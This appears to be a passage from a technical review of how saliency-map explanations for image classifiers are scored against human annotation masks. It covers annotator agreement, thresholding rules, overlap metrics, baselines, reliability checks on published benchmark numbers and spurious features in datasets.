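Topalis and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. The median was 0.81 between the radiologist's two outlines of nodules found both times, and 0.73 between the radiologist and the trainee. Benchmarks for saliency maps more often use intersection over union (IoU), which is the shared area divided by the total area covered by either region. A Dice coefficient D corresponds to an IoU of D / (2 − D), so these medians become 0.68 and 0.57. Someone who outlines the same nodule twice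 therefore typically scores about two thirds of the maximum IoU against their own first outline.

The medians leave out every nodule that appears in only one reading. Counting each of those as zero overlap would lower the average Dice coefficient from 0.80 to 0.54 for the radiologist's two readings, and from 0.72 to 0.34 for the radiologist and the trainee.

An edge error of a given size lowers IoU more when the target is small. The median nodule in LUCQUE has a volume of 89 cubic millimetres, which corresponds to a sphere about 5.5 mm across. Half a millimetre is less than the width of a pixel on a typical chest scan. If one annotator draws the edge that much further out than another, all the way round, the larger outline is 6.5 mm across and the IoU is (5.5 / 6.5)², or 0.72.

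Omissions cause a different kind of error. The radiologist marked 21 nodules only on the second reading, so a benchmark built from the first reading would treat all 21 as background. If a classifier used one of them, a saliency map that correctly highlighted it would lose points.

### How the question changes the mask

Researchers get different regions from the same photograph depending on what they ask people to do. For the gender task in Saliency-Bench, annotators outlined the areas that had helped them decide. Other projects have combined drawings from many people, tracked people's eyes or asked them to rate finished saliency maps.

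In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) had ten online workers per image draw around the areas that best explained an object's label. They combined the drawings into a graded mask, in which pixels included by more workers have higher values. For animals, the workers tended to choose faces, as the gender annotators did. Mohseni and colleagues then cut each mask down to the exact outline of the object to remove shaky edges. This also deletes anything that people deliberately marked outside the object, such as the rails under a train, so the finished masks cannot show whether people use the surroundings.

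As a test of the masks, 200 other workers rated Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs. Their ratings correlated at 0.43 with scores based on the graded masks and at 0.27 with scores based on plain outlines. The graded masks are closer to what people consider a good explanation, but they account for only about 18% of the variation in the ratings.

The raters may have caused some of the mismatch. They penalised maps that missed part of the animal more than maps that highlighted the background. They also rated the blocky maps from the explanation method LIME lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, a difference that did not match the mask-based scores. People with these habits could easily approve a map that highlighted both a nodule and a watermark.

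Eye tracking avoids errors from shaky drawing and doesn't require people to know which features they relied on. In *HSI*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 20 people looked freely at 160 images for five seconds each. In another session, the same people saw each image with a label and typed an explanation of why the label fitted. They looked at fewer features when explaining, so gaze records from free viewing are a poor substitute for explanations.

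The final dataset, HSB, contains gaze data from people doing the explanation task. Yang and colleagues sorted the 62 participants into "explorative" viewers, who looked at many features, and "focused" viewers, who looked at a few. Two data scientists rated the typed explanations, and people with more explorative eye movements tended to write better ones (the correlation was 0.48). The dataset therefore uses only the explorative viewers' gaze. That is a reasonable choice, but it makes the masks broader than they would have been with everyone included. People also look at things they don't end up using. The gaze record could look the same whether a viewer used a snowboard as evidence or considered it and rejected it.

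In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues had 24 people rate finished explanations from 20 methods instead of drawing their own. The resulting PASTA dataset contains about 633,000 ratings. The raters answered six questions, including whether the explanation matched how they would explain the category themselves and whether it was easy to understand. Each explanation received five ratings per question.

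Annotators agreed closely on whether the explanation matched their own (a weighted kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect) and less closely on whether it was easy to understand (0.73). But these figures compare one person's rating with the most common of the five ratings, which presumably include that person's own, so they overstate how well separate people agree.

A rating also allows more than one right answer. Someone could approve both a map that highlights a dog's face and one that highlights its whole body, whereas comparing them with a single mask would penalise at least one. But people can also approve a map that misrepresents the classifier. Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a program to predict the ratings and used it to adjust RISE's maps. For one image, optimising only for predicted approval raised the rating from 4.13 to 4.32 out of 5, but a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098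 to 0.033. For another image, faithfulness barely changed. Approval and faithfulness can therefore move in opposite directions, though two examples cannot establish how often this happens.

### How many annotators must agree

When several people annotate an image, someone has to decide how to combine their drawings into one mask. Suppose four radiologists outline the same nodule, each outline lies entirely inside the next, and the outlines enclose 60, 80, 100 and 140 pixels. If a saliency map highlights exactly the 100-pixel region, its score depends on how many radiologists must include a pixel for that pixel to be part of the mask.

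| Radiologists who must agree | Pixels in the mask | Pixels shared with the map | Pixels in either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 100 | 140 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |

Every row uses the same classifier, map and radiologists' drawings, so the change in score from 0.60 to 1.00 comes only from the rule.

The rule can also change which explanation method scores higher. For example, a blurry method might highlight the 140-pixel region and a sharp one the 60-pixel region. If one radiologist's mark is enough to include a pixel, the blurry method scores 1.00 and the sharp one 0.43. If all four must agree, the scores are reversed. Under Saliency-Bench's 50% rule, which needs two votes out of four, the blurry method scores 0.71 and the sharp one 0.60. A lenient rule therefore tends to favour methods with coarse maps,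 such as Grad-CAM.

The choice of rule also affects which nodules are in the dataset. Qin and colleagues list published studies that extracted between 891 and 2,669 nodules from LIDC-IDRI. They attribute the differences to updates to the collection, the software used to read its files, and the various ways of combining the radiologists' opinions.

When a benchmark requires more radiologists to agree on a nodule, the nodules that remain are clearer and easier for software to find. Hulsman and colleagues tested a detection program that found 91% of the nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, with 2.25 false alarms per scan. It could not efficiently find nodules that only one radiologist had marked. Saliency maps would probably score better on the clearer nodules too, so two benchmarks that use the same scans but different agreement rules are not directly comparable.

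### Agreement between people as a ceiling

If two radiologists' outlines typically have an IoU of 0.6, expecting 1.0 from a saliency map makes little sense. Agreement between people is a practical ceiling, so a map's score means more when compared with that ceiling than with perfection.

Researchers measured this ceiling for chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew reference masks on a test set of 668 X-rays. The masks covered ten findings, including enlarged hearts, fluid around the lungs and devices such as pacemakers. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, and the researchers scored their outlines against the masks the same way they scored the saliency maps. All five radiologists knew which findings each X-ray contained, so the comparison tested their ability to locate findings, not to diagnose them.

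The researchers compared seven explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and several of its relatives. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its average IoU was 24% below that of the three radiologists. In the pointing game, which checks only whether the map's highest point falls inside the mask, Grad-CAM scored 29% below them. The largest gap was for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76% lower.

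Grad-CAM did worse on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. The researchers suspect that its coarse grid is responsible, since the X-rays are about 2,000 pixels wide and each cell covers roughly 140 by 140 pixels. Grad-CAM did especially badly on devices such as tubes and wires. The classifier was very good at detecting them, but Grad-CAM's average IoU was 0.16, and its highest point landed on a device only 36% of the time.

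The radiologists were also far from perfect. Their highest average IoU for any finding was 0.72, for enlarged hearts. They did much better in the pointing game, with a hit rate above 90% for four of the ten findings, because people who disagree about an edge can still agree on the location. A benchmark that reports both measures can therefore show whether annotators disagreed about the location or only about its boundary.

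A saliency map can score above the ceiling set by human experts. Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For consolidation, its score was 128% higher. IoU cannot be greater than 1, so the radiologists' average was below 0.44. When experts agree this little, scoring higher than they do is weak evidence of a good explanation, and there is reason to doubt the mask itself. The two groups of radiologists may have followed different conventions, since the researchers note that institutions and regions teach people to recognise these findings differently.

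The same comparison helps interpret the nodule scores in Saliency-Bench, where Grad-CAM had an average overlap of 0.0967 for one classifier. In LUCQUE, the radiologist and the trainee had a median IoU of about 0.57 on the nodules that both found. The scans are different, and the LUCQUE figure is for whole volumes, while Saliency-Bench uses single slices. Even so, the difference is so large that disagreement about edges can explain only a small part of Grad-CAM's low score. The rest must come from other causes, such as the coarse grid or a classifier that used something other than the nodule.

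### Remedies and shared bias

Asking several people to annotate each image reduces random errors, but by less than it might seem if their errors are related. Suppose each annotator's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two annotators have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n annotators is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n).

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), four annotators reduce the variance to 0.25σ². If ρ is 0.5, four annotators reduce it only to 0.625σ², and no number of annotators can reduce it below 0.5σ². Showing annotators each other's marks or recruiting people who hold the same stereotype will probably raise ρ. Dataset builders who want a review round can reduce the harm by also publishing the marks from before the review.

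Publishing each annotator's mask separately, as LIDC-IDRI does, also helps. Unlike a single combined mask, separate masks let other researchers try several agreement rules, check whether the choice of rule changes the ranking of explanation methods, and measure how well the annotators agreed.

A soft mask keeps some of this information in one grid by setting each pixel's value to the share of annotators who included it. In the example with four outlines, the 60 pixels in the centre have a value of 1, and the surrounding bands have values of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. One way to extend IoU to such a mask is to add up the smaller of the mask and map values at each pixel, then divide by the sum of the larger ones. The 100-pixel map then scores 85 / 110, or 0.77, and nobody has to choose a threshold.

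However, soft masks are also ambiguous. A value of 0.5 could mean that the annotators disagreed about an edge, or that half of them considered the whole feature irrelevant. Mohseni and colleagues interpret higher values as greater importance, which is reasonable for an animal's face but less so for the edge of a nodule.

None of these remedies removes a bias that all the annotators share. If everyone believes that long hair shows that a person is a woman, every individual mask will include the hair, and the soft mask will give it a value of 1. The shared belief will produce high agreement, which will make the benchmark look reliable even though it is misleading. Recruiting a wider range of people might help. In Yang and colleagues' eye-tracking study, 52 of the 62 participants were women, and all were between 18 and 37. But a widespread stereotype would probably show up in a varied group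 too.

Instructions can create a shared bias even among careful experts. The LIDC-IDRI radiologists were told to outline nodules, so their outlines leave out the surrounding tissue. Qin and colleagues tested whether that tissue helps identify which patients have cancer. The airways around the nodules scored 0.69 and the blood vessels 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier for cancerous nodules could legitimately use this evidence, but it would still count as background even if all four outlines of a nodule were identical.

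## Scoring a saliency map against a mask

To score a saliency map, a program rescales it, selects the pixels with high values and counts how many lie inside the mask. Some of the choices in this procedure have nothing to do with the classifier, but they can still determine which explanation method scores highest.

### Turning the map into a region

Explanation methods use different scales. The highest value in a map might be 0.002 with one method and 40 with another, so the program first stretches every map to run from 0 to 1. The usual way is min–max normalisation,

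E′ = (E − min E) / (max E − min E),

where min E and max E are the lowest and highest values in the map. The program then highlights every pixel where E′ is at least some threshold θ. The highlighted pixels form a region B, which it can compare with the mask A.

Min–max normalisation can highlight the wrong pixels when a map has negative values, which Integrated Gradients gives to pixels that count against the category. If a map runs from −1 to 1, normalisation moves zero to 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 or less highlights every pixel that had no effect. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) instead scales each map to lie between −1 and 1 while keeping zero at zero. Extreme values can leave too few pixels highlighted. If one pixel has a value of 100 and all the others are between 0 and 10, a threshold of 0.5 highlights only that pixel.

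Researchers have studied the threshold most closely in weakly supervised object localisation, where a program learns to find objects from image labels alone, often by thresholding the same kinds of map. Many papers in this field used a threshold of 0.2, according to *MinMaxCAM* (2021). But the best value depends on the dataset, classifier and method, so a fixed threshold favours the methods that suit it. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) proposed a protocol that tries many thresholds and reports each method's best result. Under this protocol, the five newest methods did not improve much on CAM, the 2016 predecessor of Grad-CAM.

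Picking the best threshold requires the annotated masks, however. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) objects that this overestimates performance, because someone who has only image labels could not have tuned the threshold that way. The objection is weaker for a benchmark of explanations, which has masks anyway. Even so, researchers should choose the threshold on one set of images and report scores on another. They can also avoid choosing a threshold by calculating precision and recall at every threshold and summarising the curve in one number, pixel average precision.

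The threshold can reverse a comparison. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested several methods related to Grad-CAM on 859 brain MRI slices with outlined tumours. The table gives the average IoU for three of them at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 of the map's maximum. SVD-Fusion CAM is their own method, and LayerCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position in a feature map separately.

| Method | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
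|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 0.163 | 0.154 | 0.073 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.090 | 0.118 | 0.099 |
| LayerCAM | 0.080 | 0.147 | 0.159 |

SVD-Fusion CAM scores twice as high as LayerCAM at 0.3 but half as high at 0.7. The classifier, maps and masks are the same in every column.

### Measuring the overlap

Suppose an image is 100 by 100 pixels, the mask covers 400 pixels, and the highlighted region covers 900. The two share 300 pixels, so together they cover 400 + 900 − 300 = 1,000. The table shows the four common overlap scores for this region and for a map that highlights the whole image.

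| Score | Formula | 900-pixel region | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | shared pixels / pixels in either | 300 / 1,000 = 0.30 | 400 / 10,000 = 0.04 |
| Precision | shared pixels / highlighted pixels | 300 / 900 = 0.33 | 400 / 10,000 = 0.04 |
| Recall | shared pixels / mask pixels | 300 / 400 = 0.75 | 400 / 400 = 1.00 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.46 | 0.08 |

Precision falls when the map highlights pixels outside the mask, and recall falls when it misses part of the mask. A map that highlights the whole image gets perfect recall. IoU and F1 penalise both errors, and F1 equals the Dice coefficient.

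IoU, precision and recall are linked by an equation that is useful for checking published results:

1 / IoU = 1 / precision + 1 / recall − 1.

It follows that IoU is never higher than precision or recall, is never lower than precision + recall − 1, and equals precision when recall is 1.

All of these scores depend on the size of the object. If the mask covers 3,600 pixels instead of 400, a map that highlights the whole image gets an IoU of 0.36 even though it contains no information. This is higher than the 0.30 for the map that covered three quarters of the small object. A benchmark with large objects will therefore give higher scores than one with small objects, whatever the quality of the explanations.

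Object size also affects which method scores higher. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the same comparison on 1,401 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, where the boxes around the objects fill 44% of the image on average. Grad-CAM++, a version of Grad-CAM that tends to give broad maps, had an IoU of 0.428, compared with 0.261 for SVD-Fusion CAM. For objects that filled less than a tenth of the image, SVD-Fusion CAM scored higher, with 0.333 to Grad-CAM++'s 0.254. A single average over all sizes hides this difference, so a benchmark should report small and large objects separately.

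### Scores that need no threshold

The pointing game score is the share of images in which the map's highest point lies inside the mask. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the test for methods that locate objects. The test uses only one pixel of each map, so a map can pass with most of its saliency in the background.

Very small targets can make the pointing game almost impossible for a method with a coarse grid. When software enlarges a Grad-CAM map to the size of the image, the highest point ends up at the centre of a cell. A tumour smaller than a cell may contain no cell centre, in which case no Grad-CAM map can hit it. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that a target has to cover about four cells, two in each direction, to avoid this problem. In their scans, tumours of the pituitary gland covered 1.4% of the image on average,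 or 0.9 cells of an 8 by 8 grid. Grad-CAM hit 1.3% of them, about as many as a randomly chosen pixel would.

Another score uses the whole map. It adds up the saliency inside the mask and divides by the total:

share inside mask = (sum of E over A) / (sum of E over the image).

Some papers call this the energy-based pointing game. It makes sense only if the map has no negative values, and it too depends on the size of the mask. A uniform map has 4% of its saliency inside a mask that covers 4% of the image. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore divide the share of saliency inside the mask by the fraction of the image the mask covers. The result, which they call the lift, is always 1 for a uniform map.

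The correction reverses which dataset Grad-CAM appears to do better on. It placed a median of 3.4% of its saliency inside the brain tumours and 71.2% inside the boxes in the everyday photographs, but its median lift was slightly higher on the scans, at 1.65 compared with 1.53 on the photographs.

Lift also has a drawback, because its maximum depends on the size of the mask. A perfect map has a lift of 25 if the mask covers 4% of the image, but only 2.8 if it covers 36%. A mean over many images can therefore depend heavily on a few small objects. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report medians, which limits this effect.

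### Results from Saliency-Bench

The 2023 version of Saliency-Bench tested explanation methods on four of the eight datasets (gender, scenes, pets and objects). Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, already trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They retrained only its last layer for each task, so the classifier could combine patterns it already detected but not learn new ones. They also tested the attention maps of a vision transformer. The paper refers to eight explanation methods but lists nine, counting attention. For the object dataset, they used only three of the 20 categories (birds, horses and sheep), which left 765 images. They kept 20% of each dataset for testing.

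Zhang and colleagues conclude that RISE outperforms the other methods on most of the datasets. It had the highest IoU on two of the four. The table shows the methods with the highest IoU and the highest pointing score on each dataset. "Plain gradients" means the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, without further processing.

| Dataset | Highest IoU | Its pointing score | Highest pointing score | Its IoU |
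|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Attention, 0.370 | 0.380 | Attention, 0.380 | 0.370 |
| Scenes | RISE, 0.543 | 0.362 | Grad-CAM, 0.478 | 0.366 |
| Pets | RISE, 0.309 | 0.163 | Grad-CAM++, 0.343 | 0.124 |
| Objects | Plain gradients, 0.145 | 0.130 | Integrated Gradients, 0.200 | 0.139 |

The same method ranked first on both IoU and pointing score only for the gender images. For pets and objects, the method with the highest IoU had the lowest pointing score of all nine. For pets that method was RISE, so whether someone would choose it for pet photographs depends on which score they use.

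The 2025 version tested six methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients, on two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. It also included attention maps from the vision transformer ViT-B/16. These maps are hard to compare with the others because they explain a different classifier, which may have used different parts of the image. Among the methods tested on ResNet-18, Integrated Gradients had the best IoU on the gender images (0.344) and the worst pointing score (0.214).

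A map from Integrated Gradients usually looks like scattered specks. The brightest speck can easily land in the background even when most specks cluster around the face, which would explain a good IoU with a poor pointing score. Grad-CAM produces one or two smooth patches, so its highest point usually sits in the middle of a patch. In their 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between pointing scores and IoU separately for four of the methods. It was 0.9 for Grad-CAM and −0.1 for Integrated Gradients, and they suspect that the sparse maps are responsible.

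### Checking the published numbers

Several of the published scores look doubtful. On the pet photographs in the 2023 version, RISE had a recall of 0.9987, a precision of 0.3095 and an IoU of 0.3094. Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, another gradient-based method, had nearly the same scores. Recall this close to 1 means the highlighted regions contained almost the entire animal. Dividing recall by precision gives the size of the region relative to the mask, so the regions were about 3.2 times as large as the animals.

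A map that highlighted everything would produce this pattern if the pets filled about 31% of the photographs. The paper doesn't report how much of the image they fill. If they fill less than that, the highlighted regions were large but did not cover everything. In either case, readers can learn little from the IoU scores about how these methods differ, because nearly any map would give similar numbers at a low enough threshold. The scores also don't show that the maps themselves were bad. The paper's description of the experiments doesn't give the threshold, so readers can't check whether it caused the pattern.

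The pointing scores don't use a threshold, so a low threshold cannot explain them. If pets fill 31% of the image, a random pixel lands on the animal 31% of the time, but the highest point in RISE's maps landed there only 16% of the time. A method that does much worse than chance may be highlighting something in the background. The maps and masks may also have been misaligned, for example because the software resized one and cropped the other.

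The gender scores from 2023 contradict each other. IoU is always at least precision + recall − 1 for a single image, so the same bound holds for averages over the same images. Integrated Gradients has an average precision of 0.794 and an average recall of 0.723, so its average IoU must be at least 0.517, but the table lists 0.344. The IoU scores for RISE, guided backpropagation, plain gradients and attention are also below this bound.

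The three columns therefore can't all describe the same highlighted regions under the published formulas. The researchers may have used a different threshold for IoU, or their software may also have counted as correct the background pixels that the map rightly left out, which would raise precision and recall. Readers can't tell from the table alone which column is wrong, so it is safest not to rely on the gender ranking in any of the three.

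The object scores look surprisingly low compared with another group's results. Zhang and colleagues report that Grad-CAM's highest point landed on the object in 20% of their PASCAL VOC images, with an IoU of 0.052. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report 89% and 0.378 for photographs from the same collection. They used boxes, which are larger than outlines, as well as a different network and all 20 categories. These differences would explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The Saliency-Bench test set also had only 153 images, so the difference between the best and worst pointing scores (0.200 and 0.130) is about 11 images.

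According to the text of the 2025 version, Grad-CAM does better on the two medical datasets, but the table lists its IoU as the lowest on both. Zhang and colleagues may have been thinking of another metric, or the sentence may date from an earlier draft. They seem to have mixed up columns elsewhere, because the text gives 0.2859 as the IoU of Grad-CAM++ with VGG-19, while the table lists that number as its pointing score. The table is better evidence than the sentence, but only rerunning the experiments could confirm the table's numbers.

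Many of the gender and scene scores are also identical in the two versions, including the 0.344 and 0.214 for Integrated Gradients. Between versions, the gender dataset nearly tripled in size and the share of images used for testing fell from 20% to 15%. A retrained classifier and new test images would almost certainly have changed the scores at least slightly, so Zhang and colleagues probably copied the old results into the new table. The scores could still be correct for the 2023 dataset, but they should not count as a second, independent result or as evidence about the larger dataset.

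### Baselines that ignore the classifier

An explanation is supposed to reveal something about a classifier, so it should score higher than a map made without one. Three maps that are easy to make this way are one that highlights the whole image, one that highlights a blob in the centre, and the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. A benchmark that lists their scores alongside the others shows how much of a method's score comes from the layout of the photographs.

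A saliency map that always highlights the centre of the image can score well, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. In the 2016 paper that introduced the pointing game, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007 and 27.7% on COCO, whose photographs are more cluttered. A score of 70% on VOC is therefore almost no evidence that a method reveals anything about the classifier, while the same score on COCO would be impressive.

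Comparing scores with a whole-image baseline can reverse a ranking of datasets. The IoU is 0.31 for pets and 0.0967 for Grad-CAM on lung nodules, but highlighting the whole image may also score about 0.31 on the pets. A nodule ten pixels wide covers about 80 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, so highlighting the whole image would give an IoU of less than 0.002. Relative to this baseline, the nodule score is better, although it is still far below the agreement between radiologists.

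An edge detector is a useful baseline for datasets with object outlines, because outlines follow edges. Some explanation methods behave much like edge detectors. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced the weights in a classifier's final layer with random numbers, so that it could no longer classify anything, and compared the maps before and after. LayerCAM's maps barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.92), while Grad-CAM's changed a lot (0.33). LayerCAM still had the best pointing score of the existing methods on the brain scans, 31% against Grad-CAM's 20%, but its success mostly reflects the structure of the images.

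A more demanding baseline is a template for each category, made from the training masks and applied without looking at the photograph. Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, asked three experts to mark the regions that explain why a photograph counts as, say, "symmetric" or "diagonal". They then scored several automatic predictions, including these templates, against the experts' masks. The templates' average Dice score was 0.46. Highlighting the whole image scored 0.41, and a random region of the right size scored 0.24.

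The best of seven vision-language models (AI systems that take both images and text) scored 0.395 when asked to choose among numbered regions. That is lower than the score for highlighting everything, though it might pass for partial success without the baselines. An expert scored 0.87 when compared with the other two. Scores between 0.46 and 0.87 indicate some understanding of the individual photograph.

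The template and the best model had almost the same IoU, 0.325 and 0.324. The model did much better on a score for how closely the edges match, 0.44 against 0.17, because it chose among regions with accurate outlines. A benchmark therefore has to report baselines for every metric it uses.

It also helps to include a map that uses the classifier but ignores the category. Attention rollout is one example, because it doesn't use the output and so gives the same map for "cat" and "dog". *There Is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) compared several methods with records of where people looked in 284 photographs of Mexican buildings. One of its scores is the chance that a point people looked at has a higher saliency than another point, so random saliency values would score about 0.5. Rollout scored 0.70, while AttnLRP, a newer method that traces a particular category's score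 back through the network, scored 0.62.

AttnLRP was slightly ahead on one of the four gaze scores, a correlation of 0.417 compared with 0.410, and behind on the other three. Matching human gaze evidently doesn't require information about why the classifier chose one category over another. The best method overall was a version of the researchers' own method that uses the category, so category information can still help.

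### How reliable the scores are

Even a well-designed score is of little use if the top-scoring method changes with every new set of images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) tests for this with methods from psychology, where researchers also measure things they can't observe directly. It treats each explanation method as a test and each image as a rater. Inter-rater reliability is high if different images rank the methods in the same order. Inter-method reliability is high if the same images get low scores whichever method produced the map. Internal consistency is high if different metrics agree about the same method.

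The correlation of −0.1 between IoU and pointing scores for Integrated Gradients measures internal consistency, although Zhang and colleagues call their analysis "inter-method". Psychologists also repeat a test to see whether the result changes. The 2019 paper omits this repeat test because the explanation methods it considers always give the same map for the same image. RISE hides random parts of the image, so its map can vary between runs, and a benchmark that includes it should run it more than once.

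Fresz and colleagues applied two of these checks to a larger set of methods, using mosaics instead of human masks. Each mosaic is a two-by-two grid of photographs, two from a target category and two from others. A good explanation for the target category should highlight the two target photographs. The main score is the share of positive saliency that falls on those two. It works like the share inside a mask that covers half the image, so a uniform map scores 0.5.

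Krippendorff's alpha measures how consistently the methods rank from image to image, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For a ResNet-50 network, alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars, which are easy to tell apart, and 0.71 on 10,000 mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet categories. For VGG11, a smaller network, it never reached 0.6. A ranking based on a few dozen images could therefore easily change with a different sample, especially for a weaker classifier.

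The methods mostly disagreed about which images were difficult, with correlations usually below 0.8. The exception was a set of mosaics showing two similar breeds of Swiss mountain dog. The classifier had trouble telling the breeds apart, and several explanation methods did badly on the same images. If every method scores poorly on an image, the classifier may be the cause and is worth checking before the explanations.

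The metrics usually ranked the methods differently, as in Saliency-Bench, and no method did well on every metric. Fresz and colleagues recommend using several metrics and testing each combination of dataset, classifier and explanation method separately. These reliability figures apply to mosaics and may not carry over to human masks, where disagreement among annotators adds variation. But anyone with a table of scores for each image and method can calculate alpha the same way, and benchmarks could easily publish it.

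A reliable metric can still give a high score to a poor map. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map with all its saliency on one pixel would get a perfect score, as long as the pixel was in a target photograph. It would also win the pointing game and have a precision of 1 against a human mask. Measuring recall would reveal the problem, because the map's recall would be only 0.25% for the 400-pixel mask in the example above.

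They also describe a case that no combination of overlap scores would catch. Suppose all the photographs in one category share a background that no other category has, and the classifier relies on it. An explanation that highlights the background then scores high on the mosaics, because the background is part of the target photographs.

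## Checking whether the classifier uses features outside the mask

Researchers have to test separately whether the classifier relies on a spurious feature, and the right test depends on how the feature got into the data and where it appears in the image.

### How spurious features enter the data

Some spurious features reflect what people photograph, such as the snowboards and kitchenware that often appear with one gender in COCO. In two of Gao and colleagues' examples, the saliency map highlighted a bicycle and a horse.

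The photographs of men and women also differ in less obvious ways. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on altered COCO photographs to find which visual cues correlate with the gender labels. Many people labelled male were on grassy sports fields, while many labelled female appeared in close-ups. The results were similar with equal numbers of men and women, which supports Gao and colleagues' warning that balancing the labels does not remove such associations.

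Combining collections can create a much stronger association. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the pancreas dataset in Saliency-Bench has scans from different sources, which could bias it. The source matches the label exactly, since the 80 healthy scans come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the 281 scans with tumours come from a cancer hospital in New York. A classifier that recognised the source would label every training and test image correctly without using the tumour.

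*MDMU-Net*, a paper on outlining pancreatic tumours, describes the NIH collection as scans of 17 healthy kidney donors and 65 people without major abdominal disease, made on Philips and Siemens scanners. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Image Analysis*, a review, the New York patients all had surgery for their tumours. Both hospitals scanned patients at the same stage after injecting the contrast dye, so the timing should not reveal which hospital a scan came from. But the scanners, their settings and the patients' general health may differ. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, a review from 2026, warns that models built on narrow datasets often fail with other patients, imaging protocols and hospitals.

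A medical student outlined the healthy pancreases in the NIH scans, but an abdominal radiologist outlined the tumours in New York, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Image Analysis*. The benchmark paper gives two conflicting accounts of who drew the tumour masks, and this evidence suggests that both are probably wrong.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia classifier that relied on visible markers hospitals had left on chest X-rays. Both the markers and the share of patients with pneumonia differed between hospitals, so a marker helped predict the diagnosis. Researchers call this kind of reliance the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

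Finally, researchers can introduce a spurious feature when they prepare the images. For example, the cropping in Saliency-Bench may let a classifier use the surrounding anatomy to tell nodule images from negatives. The 2025 version has only one negative for each positive, and the choice of negatives could make this easier or harder.

### Inside the mask, outside it or everywhere

Meister and colleagues' experiments show how much information about the gender label each part of a photograph contains. They measured performance by AUC, which is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random image from one category than to a random image from the other. Guessing gives 50%. For each row of the table except the last, they altered the training and test photographs in the same way and used them to train and test a neural network. For the last row, they used a much simpler model whose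 only inputs were the average red, green and blue values.

| What the model received | AUC on COCO |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 93.4% |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% |
| White silhouette of the person on a black background | 74.8% |
| Background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| Average colour of the photograph | 58.0% |

The 70.8% comes from features outside the person, such as sports equipment. These features are the easiest to expose with a saliency map, because an accurate map would highlight an area outside the mask.

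Other spurious features are inside the mask, like the long hair that an annotator might circle as evidence that someone is a woman. A map that highlights such a feature looks correct.

Delzer and Bender describe a classifier that has to distinguish early ovarian follicles from growing ones in microscope images. The correct evidence is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles are usually also larger. Sorting by size alone would classify 82% of the 1,507 images correctly. The surrounding tissue was blacked out, so the classifier had no background to rely on, but it was still right only 48% of the time on the hardest combination of size and stage, compared with 84.5% overall.

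A spurious feature can also cover the whole image, like the average colour in the table. In Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images for detecting breast cancer that has spread, one hospital's images are pinker and another's are more purple. The colour is the same inside and outside the tumour, so a saliency map that highlights the tumour doesn't show whether the classifier used the shape of the cells or their colour.

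These AUC figures describe what a dataset contains. A classifier trained on whole photographs may ignore the background even though it is informative, so finding out what a particular classifier uses requires testing it.

### Judging reliance from saliency maps

Gao and colleagues tried to measure reliance by having three annotators judge Grad-CAM saliency maps for a gender classifier on 750 test photographs. A map counted as reasonable if most annotators thought it showed enough evidence of gender and nothing irrelevant. The table combines these judgements with whether the classifier was right.

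| | Reasonable map | Unreasonable map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 306 | 310 | 616 |
| Classifier wrong | 33 | 101 | 134 |
| Total | 339 | 411 | 750 |

The classifier classified 82% of the photographs correctly, but only 45% of the maps were reasonable. About half of its correct answers came with a map that highlighted the wrong things or too little of the right ones.

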